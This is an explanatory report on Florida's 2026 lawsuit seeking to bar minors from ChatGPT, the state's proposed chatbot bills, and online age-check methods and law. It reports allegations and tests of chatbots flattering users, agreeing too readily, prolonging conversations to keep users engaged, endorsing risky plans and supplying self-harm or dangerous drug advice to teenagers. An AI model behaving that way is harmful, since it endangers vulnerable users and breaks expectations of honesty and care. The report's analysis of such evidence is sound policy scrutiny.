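# Florida's attempt to restrict minors' access to AI chatbots, and the spread of online age checks

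## What an age gate is and where it can be placed

In 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and asked a court to bar minors from using the chatbot. Florida lawmakers also proposed a law that would require chatbot operators to determine their users' ages. Florida may be part of a wider trend, since governments have also been introducing age checks for pornography sites, social media and app stores.

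An age gate is a rule or system that makes access to all or part of a service depend on the user's age. It needs a way to establish the user's age and a consequence for users who are too young. For chatbots, it also matters which products the rule covers. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, which people can use for many kinds of tasks. A companion chatbot simulates a continuing human relationship, such as a friendship or romance, though state laws define the category differently.

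### How a service establishes age

Age assurance covers all ways of establishing a user's age or age range. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, compares the methods now in use. The methods differ widely in what information the user provides and who ends up holding it.

Self-declaration is the least demanding method. The user types a birth date or ticks a box, and the service's operator receives the answer. Nobody checks it, so a child can get in by typing an earlier birth year.

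Age verification relies on a document or a record. Typically the user photographs a driver's licence or passport, sometimes adding a selfie, and the pictures go to an age verification provider, an outside company hired by the service. The provider learns the user's name, address and which service they are trying to enter, while the service learns only whether they are old enough. Rescorla and colleagues point out that no technical barrier stops the two companies from combining their data, and that the user cannot tell whether they have. If the check uses a record instead of a document, the user supplies a credit card number, a mobile phone number or a link to a bank account. With a bank link, the provider learns which bank the user has, and the bank learns that its customer is going through an age check.

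Some newer systems disclose much less. A phone can use a digital driver's licence and a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that its owner is over 18 without revealing to anyone who the owner is. Few services offer this yet.

Age estimation is a guess from a physical trait, usually a face. The user supplies a selfie or a short video, and the provider receives an image that it could also use to identify the person. The software returns a spread of probable ages, with no birth date attached. Age prediction is a guess from how an account behaves, such as its topics and hours of use. Here the user hands over nothing new and may never notice the check, but the service has to build and keep a profile of the user's behaviour, and it can say nothing about someone who arrived a minute ago. (Both kinds of guess go wrong, and stored identity documents can leak, as they did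 at the chat platform Discord.)

An age signal is an age range that a phone's operating system or app store passes to apps. The user or a parent gives age information once to the company that runs the operating system or store, and app developers then receive only the range. The company still has to establish the user's age, so a signal based on a self-declared birth date is no more reliable than that date.

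The vocabulary for age checks is not settled. Biometric Update's *New age assurance standard the culmination of enormous amount of work* quotes a draft of the international standard on age assurance that classes guesses from behaviour as "estimation", along with guesses from faces. Anyone reading a statute that requires "age verification" has to check what the term means there.

Operators combine methods because no single method works for everyone. They commonly start with an easy check, such as a selfie, and ask for a document only from people who appear to be near the age limit. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank on data privacy, gives the example of a boy who enters his birth date to start an online game and later wants something that requires stronger evidence that he is at least 16. He has no driver's licence, so he can connect a bank account or a school record, or a parent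 whom the system has already verified as an adult can vouch for him. Only about 25% of American 16-year-olds had a driver's licence in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Challenges with Identifying Minors Online*.

### Four places for the gate

An age gate can be placed on a website, so that the operator checks every visitor's age before showing any content. This suits pornography sites, because many of their visitors have no account. The operator must also work out which visitors are in a state whose law applies, usually from their IP addresses. A VPN routes a user's traffic through a server in another location, so it can make someone in Florida appear to be elsewhere.

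The operator can instead check age at the account level, either at sign-up or later. Because it then deals with the same user for months, it can use age prediction to correct a false birth date. However, an account gate only checks people who have accounts. ChatGPT works without one, as Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) notes, so if OpenAI used an account gate, it would have to decide whether to turn away people who never sign in, treat them all as minors, or let them through.

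An app store can check a user's age once for thousands of apps, then refuse a download or ask a parent to approve it. This is fairly easy on phones because most apps reach them through a store that the phone's maker or operating system vendor controls. The store's check doesn't apply when someone uses a chatbot in a web browser instead of its app.

The last place to put an age gate is the operating system, which can block apps itself or send them an age signal. It reaches further than the app store, but it works less well on desktop computers, where owners can install what they like, and a minor can get round it by using a device that an adult has unlocked. Children also use devices other than their own. Among the young AI users Common Sense Media surveyed, 78% used AI on a personal device, 44% on a school computer or tablet, and 26% on a shared family device. If a parent set up a shared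 tablet and nobody added a child's profile, it would send apps the parent's age.

### What the gate does, and to whom

The strictest age gates bar minors altogether. Less strict ones admit them with a parent's consent, and the least strict admit them but switch off certain features, such as personalised feeds, late-night notifications or sexual conversation. Rescorla and colleagues call this last approach "safer defaults" and say it mostly concerns services such as AI chatbots, search, games and social media. Their standard examples of blocking are gambling and pornography. Florida's request to bar minors from ChatGPT would apply to a general-purpose tool the kind of restriction the law applies to casinos. The choice of restriction also affects how well an age gate works, since teenagers who can still get most of what they want have less reason to evade it.

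An operator seeking parental consent can confirm that the person consenting is an adult, but it is much harder to confirm that this adult is the child's parent. Under staff guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national rules on children's privacy, an operator does not also have to establish parenthood if it gives proper notice and correctly uses a credit card or government ID to obtain consent.

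All of these arrangements affect adults. A clerk selling beer can ask only young-looking customers for a licence, but a website operator cannot see its users, so it has to sort all of them to find the minors. Adults who want the unrestricted service must therefore show that they are adults. Age prediction is closest to the clerk's judgment by appearance, but it profiles adults along with children, and an adult it mistakes for a minor has to prove their age. Face estimation turns away some people just over the age limit because it cannot tell them from people just under it. Those people then need an identity document, which many adults lack. Stricter settings block more minors, but also more of these adults. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no technically feasible system could keep out all minors without also blocking large numbers of adults.

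### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

A gate in front of chatbots would affect most American teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson et al., 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, which ran in September and October 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. Respondents had used them to search for information (57%), to get help with schoolwork (54%) and for fun (47%). Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

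Later surveys give higher figures, though none asked quite the same question. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used a chatbot. They named ChatGPT far more often than any other AI tool as the one they used most. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported the group's newest census, which had 1,211 respondents aged 9 to 17. It counted only AI use in free time, and found that 77% of teenagers had used AI this way and 47% did so at least weekly.

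The surveys disagree most about emotional use, which is also legislators' main worry. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That is about five times Pew's 12%. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, because a student who feels overwhelmed and asks a chatbot to organize her homework fits JED's description but might not call it emotional support. Common Sense Media's March survey falls in between, with 37% of young AI users saying they had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI.

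JED's researchers also found that students who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts and attempts. They caution that chatbots may be making these students worse, or that students who are already struggling may be more likely to turn to chatbots. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations. An age gate would help in the first case, but in the second it might take away something that distressed teenagers use, whether or not it helps them.

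### COPPA and the age of 13

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used one, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. Both the age limit and its weak enforcement go back to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. It covers commercial services aimed at children under 13, and other services whose operators have "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. These operators must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. A general-audience service can avoid these requirements by refusing users under 13, which FTC staff guidance confirms is allowed. The law doesn't require such a service to ask users their age. If it does ask, in a neutral way, it may rely on the answer,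 even a false one, until it learns otherwise. Setting a minimum age of 13 and asking for a birth date is therefore the easy way to comply, and an operator has fewer duties if it doesn't find out its users' real ages.

The age threshold of 13 in COPPA, the US children's online privacy law, was a political compromise, not a judgment about what content children are ready for. Ed Markey, who helped to pass the law, had wanted to require parental consent for users aged 16 and under, but lawmakers settled on under 13. "It was the best I could do," Markey said later, as quoted in IAPP's *COPPA in need of update, increased age requirement*. Researchers quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How 13 Became the Internet’s Age of Adulthood* (2019) found that parents and young people generally misunderstood the age rule, and that most did not know it concerned privacy.

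COPPA even hindered better checks, because a selfie or an ID from a 12-year-old is itself personal information that requires a parent's prior consent. In a February 2026 policy statement, the FTC said it would not take COPPA enforcement action against general-audience and mixed-audience services for collecting such data without that consent, provided that they use it only to determine age, protect it and delete it promptly. The statement does not require anyone to check ages, but it shows that the FTC favors stronger checks than asking users for their birth date.

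### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech and people's access to it. It does not bind private companies, so OpenAI may put any age gate it likes on ChatGPT, but a statute or court order requiring one can be challenged.

Minors have speech rights too, though narrower ones for sexual material. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* restates that states may keep minors, but not adults, from seeing sexual material that is obscene only for minors. Most of what teenagers ask chatbots for, such as help with algebra, is not in that category. Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all.

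When a law burdens protected speech, judges apply one of two main levels of scrutiny. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that its interest is compelling and that no other way of serving it would restrict speech less. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* defines intermediate scrutiny as requiring proof that the law serves an important interest and is not substantially broader than necessary.

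The level of scrutiny depends on the kind of law. A law that singles out speech for its subject or message ordinarily gets strict scrutiny. A content-neutral law, which restricts speech regardless of what is said, gets intermediate scrutiny, as does a law that burdens protected speech only incidentally. A ban on chatbots discussing suicide with minors would clearly depend on content. A rule for every chatbot that keeps up a continuing relationship with its user is harder to classify. A state would say that the rule regulates how a product works, and a challenger would answer that the relationship consists of conversation. The Supreme Court's decision on Texas's age check for adult sites also depended on how the Court classified the law.

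Whether a court applies strict or intermediate scrutiny matters a great deal for an age gate. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger can defeat the law by pointing to a less restrictive option that would work as well, such as filtering software that parents install on a child's phone. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state does not have to choose the less restrictive option, as long as its own does not burden far more speech than necessary.

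## Florida's lawsuit to keep minors off ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Florida was the first state to sue the company. Uthmeier initially sought money, parental controls and an order protecting the data of children under 13. Nearly four months later, the state asked a judge to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT altogether. It is relying on a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices rather than a chatbot statute.

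### The complaint of June 1

Uthmeier's office filed the case in state circuit court in Highlands County, in rural central Florida. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses five OpenAI companies and Altman personally of selling ChatGPT as safe, including for teenagers, while knowing it was not. Four of the ten counts use the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Three of those allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and the other takes its standard from COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. The remaining counts are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, a claim against conduct that harms public health or safety.

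The state alleges the following about age checks and parental controls:

- Anyone can use the free version without an account, and it has no age check of any kind. OpenAI starts collecting personal data as soon as the conversation starts, before a child or parent has seen any terms of service.
- The paid version asks for the user's age but does not verify it, so a child can enter a false birth date.
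- OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's. Even then OpenAI alerts the parent only in "limited situations".
- A parent has no way to see what a child has told ChatGPT.

Florida also says tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13, though it does not explain how it got that number.

The state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, plus damages that Uthmeier said could run to billions of dollars (The Daily Record, 2026). He proposed a fairly modest change to the product itself, with OpenAI "changing the program to ensure there are parental controls", as quoted in Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The list of orders the state requests at the end of the complaint does not include a ban on minors.

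### To federal court and back

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in Fort Pierce, before Judge Aileen Cannon. The company argued that the state had raised questions of federal law by invoking COPPA, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida's lawyers had anticipated this argument and written in the complaint that they were bringing no federal claim and cited federal statutes only as evidence of public policy. On July 10 they asked Cannon to send the case back to state court.

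The federal court sent the case back to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) gives two reasons. A state consumer claim does not become a federal case just because it relies on a breach of federal law. And "complete preemption," which treats state claims as federal when Congress has fully taken over a field, did not apply. The decision settled only which court would hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that COPPA displaces the count based on it.

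### The motion of September 28

With the case back in state court, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the orders Florida wants. The motion is more specific than the June complaint about how ChatGPT should behave, and it adds a request to ban minors.

| Subject | Complaint, June 1 | Motion, September 28 |
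|---|---|---|
| Use by minors | No specific order requested | Bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT |
| Data from children under 13 | No collection without notice to parents and their verifiable consent | No collection without parental consent and other safeguards |
| Claims about safety | Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and warn of them | Stop misrepresenting its safety, reliability and accuracy |
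| Human-like design | Alleged as an unfair and deceptive practice | Restrict it, including the use of first-person language |
| Prolonging conversations | Alleged as an unfair practice | Stop ChatGPT from doing it to keep users engaged |

The state also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. By the end of September 2026, news outlets had reported no hearing or ruling on the motion.

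The requests about design would not require age checks. If ChatGPT stopped calling itself "I" and stopped suggesting more things to talk about, the changes would apply to users of all ages, including adults who like the product as it is. The ban on minors would leave the product unchanged for adults, but OpenAI would have to determine who is an adult.

To get a temporary injunction, Florida has to persuade the judge that it will probably win the case. Uthmeier failed to do that in an earlier case, when federal judge Mark Walker refused his August 2025 request for a temporary injunction to keep children off Snapchat. Walker found that the Florida social media law behind the request was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). An appeals court has since taken up that law. OpenAI can also raise a constitutional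 objection, and its strength depends partly on whether a chatbot's replies count as speech.

A business that wants a temporary injunction in Florida must normally post a bond, which covers the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A judge can waive the bond when the state requests the injunction, according to Jimerson Firm's *What is a temporary injunction and when can a business get one* (2026).

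### How a consumer law could produce an age gate

The Florida act prohibits unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices in general terms, and judges decide case by case what those terms cover. In the decisions the Attorney General's Office relies on, a practice is unfair if, for example, it offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. The attorney general can ask a court to forbid such a practice.

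Florida applies this to age checks by calling their absence the unfair practice. It accuses OpenAI of offering a dangerous product that "provides content unsuitable for children without requiring any age verification". If a judge agrees and orders OpenAI to stop, the company could verify ages, remove the unsuitable content for everybody, or withdraw ChatGPT from Florida. It would most likely verify ages, which would give Florida an age gate without its legislature voting for one.

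Florida also relies on COPPA. Breaking any law against unfair or deceptive practices violates the Florida act, and the state argues that COPPA is such a law. This part of the case looks weaker, because Florida infers the "actual knowledge" that COPPA requires from widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT, and OpenAI can know that children are among its users without knowing which users they are. COPPA also covers only children under 13, so it cannot justify excluding a 16-year-old.

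A ban would also go much further than fixing the practices in the complaint. The state objects that children can use ChatGPT without age verification or a parent's consent. The obvious remedy would be to require both, which would let a 17-year-old with willing parents keep using it. To justify barring that teenager, Florida has to show that ChatGPT is too dangerous for minors even with a parent's permission. That depends on the evidence of harm, which I discuss below.

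### How far an order would reach

An injunction would bind only the OpenAI companies and Altman, so a teenager whom ChatGPT turned away could still use chatbots from Google, Anthropic or the companies that make companion chatbots. A statute would cover the whole market. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to the motion by saying the company wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry rather than one company.

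The order would also stop at the state line, so a teenager could get round it with a VPN.

Within Florida, though, the effect would be broad. The state counts millions of ChatGPT users there, and most are presumably adults. OpenAI could not identify the minors without assessing everyone's age. The free version works without an account, so the company would probably have to make people sign in before asking a question, or check them some other way. The judge would also have to decide how accurate the check must be. OpenAI could not obey an order that tolerated no mistakes, given the limits that the Knight-Georgetown Institute researchers describe. The company would have good reason to choose strict settings, because it would risk penalties for every minor it let in but none for adults it wrongly kept out.

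### The evidence of harm

Florida has to do more than prove that ChatGPT can be dangerous. Under a test the state quotes, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

Florida's most serious allegations concern deaths and attacks, and they are mostly about adults. The only person the state clearly identifies as a minor in these cases is Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Florida takes the details from his parents' lawsuit, in which they allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death. Sam Nelson died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a mixture of drugs was safe. The state calls him a "Texas teen", but the article it cites describes him as a college student. A ban on minors would not have affected the two Florida cases,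 the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and the 2026 deaths of two University of South Florida graduate students, because neither suspect was a minor.

The best evidence that ChatGPT itself gives minors dangerous answers comes from a test published in August 2025 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then supplied detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The group rated just over half of the 1,200 replies it tested as harmful. Walker and Lotz report that Florida, in the September motion, quotes the reaction of the group's chief executive: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails". The test shows how ChatGPT answered such users at the time, but no real children took part, so it cannot show how often children ask for such things or what they do with the answers. It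 also came a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls.

Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, ran a similar test on ten chatbots, posing as distressed adolescents who proposed bad ideas and counting how many chatbots went along. Nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without seeing anyone, and three supported a teenager's wish to date an older teacher. These rates are imprecise because each chatbot accounts for ten percentage points. Clark studied chatbots used for therapy and companionship, so his results don't measure how ChatGPT behaves.

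Some of the research did involve real teenagers. Florida Atlantic University researchers surveyed teenagers and reported the following results for those who used chatbots:

- 32% said a chatbot had asked them for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable.
- 23% had felt manipulated or pressured.
- 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm.
- 13% had seen suicidal messages.

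I give this survey more weight than the simulations because minors are describing their own experience. But it covers chatbots in general, and the state does not distinguish ChatGPT from companion chatbots built for romance or role play.

The state's evidence on addiction has the same problem. Researchers at Drexel University read 318 Reddit posts by people who said they were aged 13 to 17, and found signs of all six components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. Some of the teenagers wrote that they had lost sleep or fallen behind at school. The posts came from a forum for users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, and people who post about being unable to stop are not typical of its users, let alone ChatGPT's. The study is useful for describing overuse, but a judge can't use it to determine how common overuse is.

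### Loneliness and writing

Florida cites a four-week MIT Media Lab experiment to support its claim that ChatGPT makes people lonely. The 981 participants were all adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot.

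The word "randomized" in the study's title makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because participants chose for themselves how much time to spend with ChatGPT. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT more. The JED Foundation's survey of students has the same weakness, as its researchers acknowledged. Even if heavy use does cause loneliness in adults, this study doesn't show how it affects 14-year-olds.

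The claim about thinking skills relies mainly on another Media Lab study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Its 54 participants, aged 18 to 39, wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Florida adds that 83% of the AI users (15 of 18) could not remember a passage they had just written.

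I think Florida overreads this finding when it writes of a "physiological" cost to users, because it isn't evidence of brain damage. People who let a chatbot do much of the writing work less hard at it and have less to remember afterwards. To test whether the effect persisted, the researchers held a later session in which participants switched methods, but only 18 people took part, too few to settle much.

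The other studies of thinking that Florida cites also had older subjects. One found that university students who researched a scientific question with ChatGPT showed weaker reasoning than those who used a search engine. Another asked office workers to rate their own critical thinking, and a third tested physicians. For schoolchildren, Florida relies on a report from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, whose researchers reviewed existing studies and interviewed students, parents and teachers. One student's comment that with AI "You don't need to (use) your brain" may be familiar to teachers, but it is not a measurement of AI's effect on thinking.

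The evidence gives a judge good reason to worry about some of ChatGPT's answers to some teenagers, especially on self-harm, but Florida has shown almost nothing about loneliness or cognitive decline in minors. An order restricting the worrying answers, or the features that prolong conversations, would be easier to defend than one barring all minors from all uses.

### What minors gain

The Florida Attorney General's Office repeatedly asserts that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, as its legal test requires, but it doesn't estimate the benefits. Uthmeier acknowledged in June that ChatGPT has good uses, according to Law360.

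Most teenagers' use of chatbots is ordinary. In Pew's survey, schoolwork and searching for information were far more common than emotional support. A ban on minors would stop all of these uses, though they don't always benefit the teenager. A student who has ChatGPT write her essay and one who asks it to explain photosynthesis again both count as getting help with schoolwork, but only the second is likely to learn much.

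Two of Florida's sources record benefits that the state leaves out. The Brookings researchers judged that the risks of AI in schools currently outweigh the benefits, but teachers told them that AI helps pupils learning a second language, for instance by rewriting a passage at their reading level. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers is the source for Florida's figure that a third of users had discussed serious matters with an AI companion instead of a person. In the same survey, 39% of users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion. This figure is also self-reported and about companions, so it deserves the same caution as the reported harms.

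Neither side of this comparison is well measured. That weakens any claim by OpenAI that ChatGPT is good for teenagers, but it is a bigger problem for Florida, which has to prove its case and is asking for the ban before a trial.

### OpenAI's answer and the privacy question

OpenAI told PYMNTS in June that "we believe minors need significant protection" and that it had already put safeguards in place (*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*). The company pointed to its parental tools and its age prediction system (Waagmeester, 2026, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*).

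The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Florida says the free version has no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", and its passage on age checks does not mention age prediction. Age prediction isn't verification, so Florida may be right that the free version has no age verification. Whether it also has no gatekeeping depends on how well the prediction system works and whether it does anything for people who never sign in.

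OpenAI has a better answer on some of the worst incidents. By the state's account, Raine, Nelson and several others used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has admitted agreed with users too readily. The company said in June that it had retired, in February 2026, the version behind many of the incidents, Law360 reported. That helps OpenAI more against an injunction, which is meant to prevent future harm, because Florida needs evidence that the current models behave the same way. It helps little against claims for damages, which concern past harm.

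The test also requires that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and OpenAI can argue that parents who want alerts can link their accounts. Florida already objects in its complaint that linking is optional and that alerts are limited. It also argues that the public cannot avoid ChatGPT's harms because OpenAI makes no effort to tell people about them.

Privacy advocates have reason to like the lawsuit but be nervous about the motion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, welcomed the suit on the day Uthmeier filed it. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), EPIC treated the case as a sign that existing law already covers AI companies. But EPIC wrote this in June, when the state was asking for parental consent and honest marketing, so its support for the suit doesn't imply support for a ban on minors. Florida's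 complaint accuses OpenAI of collecting too much personal information from people who don't understand what they are giving away. To enforce the ban Florida now wants, OpenAI would probably have to collect more of it, including selfies or identity documents from adults who currently use ChatGPT without giving their names.

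## Florida's proposed chatbot laws

In 2026, Florida politicians proposed two statutes that would apply to chatbot companies generally. Governor Ron DeSantis backed the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", which required a parent's consent but did not require companies to check users' ages. The state Senate passed it twice, but the House never voted on it. In October, Attorney General James Uthmeier, who is suing OpenAI, announced the Safe Screens Act, which would require chatbot operators to determine users' ages.

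### Which chatbots the Bill of Rights covered

Senator Tom Leek filed the bill as SB 482 in December 2025. MultiState's *Inside Florida's “AI Bill of Rights”* identifies HB 1395 as the House version. SB 482 opened with a list of twelve rights, including a parent's right to supervise and limit a child's use of AI, but the list created no new legal rights. Some of the binding rules that followed covered AI teaching tools in schools. With some exceptions, schools could not give pupils access to these tools before a specified grade, and they had to notify parents and let them opt out. The bill required a parent's consent for a minor's account only on companion chatbots.

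The Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), the version senators passed in March, defined a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It had to be capable of doing so in these ways:

- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep it going
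- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt
- sustaining a continuing dialogue tailored to the user.

The definition excluded chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, AI teaching tools in schools, and smart speakers that form no lasting relationship with the user. It also excluded characters in video games and theme parks, provided they kept to the game or park and avoided subjects such as self-harm.

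It is unclear whether the definition would have covered ChatGPT, which can remember past conversations and keep up a long personal dialogue. OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT does not ask emotional questions unprompted, and the state could have answered that the definition covered anything "capable of" doing so. The exemption for technical help would not have resolved the question, because people also use ChatGPT for many other purposes. A 15-year-old might have needed a parent's consent to get help with algebra from ChatGPT, depending on how a judge read the definition.

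### What parents could do

A companion chatbot platform would have had to refuse an account to anyone under 18 unless a parent or guardian consented. The term "account holder" included anyone the platform recognised by a unique identifier, so the rule could have reached people who never signed up.

The rule applied only if the platform knew or had reason to believe that the user was a Florida resident, meaning someone who had lived in the state for more than six of the previous twelve months. An IP address can suggest that someone is in Florida but can't show how long they have lived there.

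If a parent consented, the platform would have had to let them limit how long the child used the chatbot each day, choose the permitted days and hours, block contact with other users, and get copies of every conversation, past and present. It would also have had to alert the parent promptly if the child expressed a wish or intention to hurt themselves or someone else.

Letting parents read their children's conversations would have addressed one of Florida's complaints about ChatGPT, that parents cannot see what their children tell it. It would also have let parents read a 17-year-old's questions about sexuality or abuse at home, which the teenager might most want to keep from them. The bill made no exception for older teenagers or for conversations about the parent. It also did not specify how a platform should confirm that the adult giving consent was the child's parent, although it let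 the attorney general's department write rules that might have done so.

With consent, a minor could have used most of a companion chatbot's features, including defining ones such as its memory and emotional questions. The platform would have had to remind the minor, at the start and at least once an hour, that the chatbot was not human and that they should take a break. It would also have had to take reasonable measures against sexual material harmful to minors.

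### An age limit without an age check

SB 482 required platforms to close any account they treated as a minor's when targeting content or advertising, unless a parent had consented. Florida's social media law, HB 3, uses much the same mechanism. SB 482 did not directly require platforms to find out how old their users were, and it named no method for doing so.

The account holder would have had 90 days to dispute the closure, and the account would have stayed open in the meantime. A child could have kept using the chatbot for three months after the platform classed them as a minor. The bill did not specify what evidence would win a dispute, and an adult wrongly classed as a minor might have had to send an identity document to keep the account.

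A platform could have avoided this particular duty by not sorting its users by age at all. COPPA creates a similar incentive.

The attorney general's department could have sought a penalty of up to $50,000 for a knowing or reckless violation, plus punitive damages if the violation was part of a consistent pattern. A child could have recovered up to $10,000 more through a lawsuit brought on their behalf. The department could have given a platform 45 days to fix a violation, but not if the platform had "willfully or knowingly disregarded the account holder's age".

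A platform's liability therefore depended on what counted as reckless. A platform that asked for a birth date and received a false one might have been safe, but its position would have been weaker if the user then spent weeks talking about seventh grade. A cautious company would probably have checked ages even though the bill did not require it.

A commentary in Your Observer, a Florida news outlet, predicts this effect from laws of this kind. It argues that "when penalties are high and the standard is vague", companies collect more data on every user because that is the easiest approach to defend if a regulator later asks questions. The commentary describes SB 482 as extending age verification to companion chatbots. That overstates what the bill required, but companies might have verified ages anyway.

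Another part of the bill might have made those checks harder. It prohibited AI companies from disclosing users' personal information unless they first removed anything that could identify them. It made an exception for disclosures that federal law specifically authorises, but not for age checks. A chatbot company that sent a user's name or email address to an outside age verification provider might have broken this rule. The company would have been safer if the user dealt with the provider directly and the company received only a yes or no.

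Some of the protections required no age check. Operators of nearly all chatbots, including general-purpose ones, would have had to tell every user that they were not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least hourly after that.

### Two votes in the Senate, none in the House

The bill had almost no opposition in the Senate. The Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026) records committee votes of 10–0 and 18–0, and a 35–2 floor vote on March 4. The House received the bill the next day but took no action, and it died on March 13. A separate House bill on companion chatbots, HB 659, also failed.

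Senate leaders had argued that generative AI can imitate human interaction in ways that mislead people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, according to The Capitolist's *Florida Senate passes AI “Bill of Rights” with new chatbot, child-protection rules* (2026). In April, DeSantis added the subject to a special session of the legislature. He wrote in his proclamation that Florida had a duty to protect its residents, especially minors, from harmful and misleading conduct by big companies that run AI platforms (DeSantis, 2026).

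Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the bill as SB 2-D. The Senate passed it 37–1 on April 28, with Erin Grall, a Republican, casting the only vote against (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*).

House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, had already announced that morning that the House would deal only with redrawing the state's congressional districts. He gave the procedural reason that nobody had filed an AI bill before the session opened, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*.

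The filing date is probably not the whole explanation, because the House had SB 482 for more than a week in March and did not act on it. WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026) also quotes Perez saying that the House remained "fairly clear on our position" against the governor's proposals.

Relations between the two men were poor, and WLRN (2026) describes the House under Perez as staunchly opposed to most of DeSantis's ideas. AI also divided their party. DeSantis was one of the few Republicans to oppose the technology, which put him at odds with President Donald Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) presents the stalled bill as evidence of a Republican split over whether states should regulate AI at all. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that after Perez's announcement, DeSantis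 accused House Republicans of siding with the "Big Tech cartel".

### The Safe Screens Act

Uthmeier announced the Safe Screens Act on October 22, 2026, twelve days before Florida's general election. (In September he had also said he would seek criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).)

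The new proposal covers much more than chatbots. WFTV's *Florida proposal would limit teens' social media use to two hours* (2026) reports that social media apps would have to shut out users aged 14 to 17 from 11 p.m., and that these users could spend no more than two hours a day and 60 hours a month on social media. The monthly limit adds very little, because a teenager who used the full two hours every day would lose only the last two hours of a 31-day month.

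Enforcing these limits also requires an age check, to identify users who are 14 to 17. If the two hours cover all social media together, no app can enforce the limit alone, because TikTok, for example, has no record of how long a teenager has spent on Instagram. The phone's operating system could add up the time, or the companies could share records of teenagers' use. If each app counts separately, a teenager could spend two hours on one and then move to the next.

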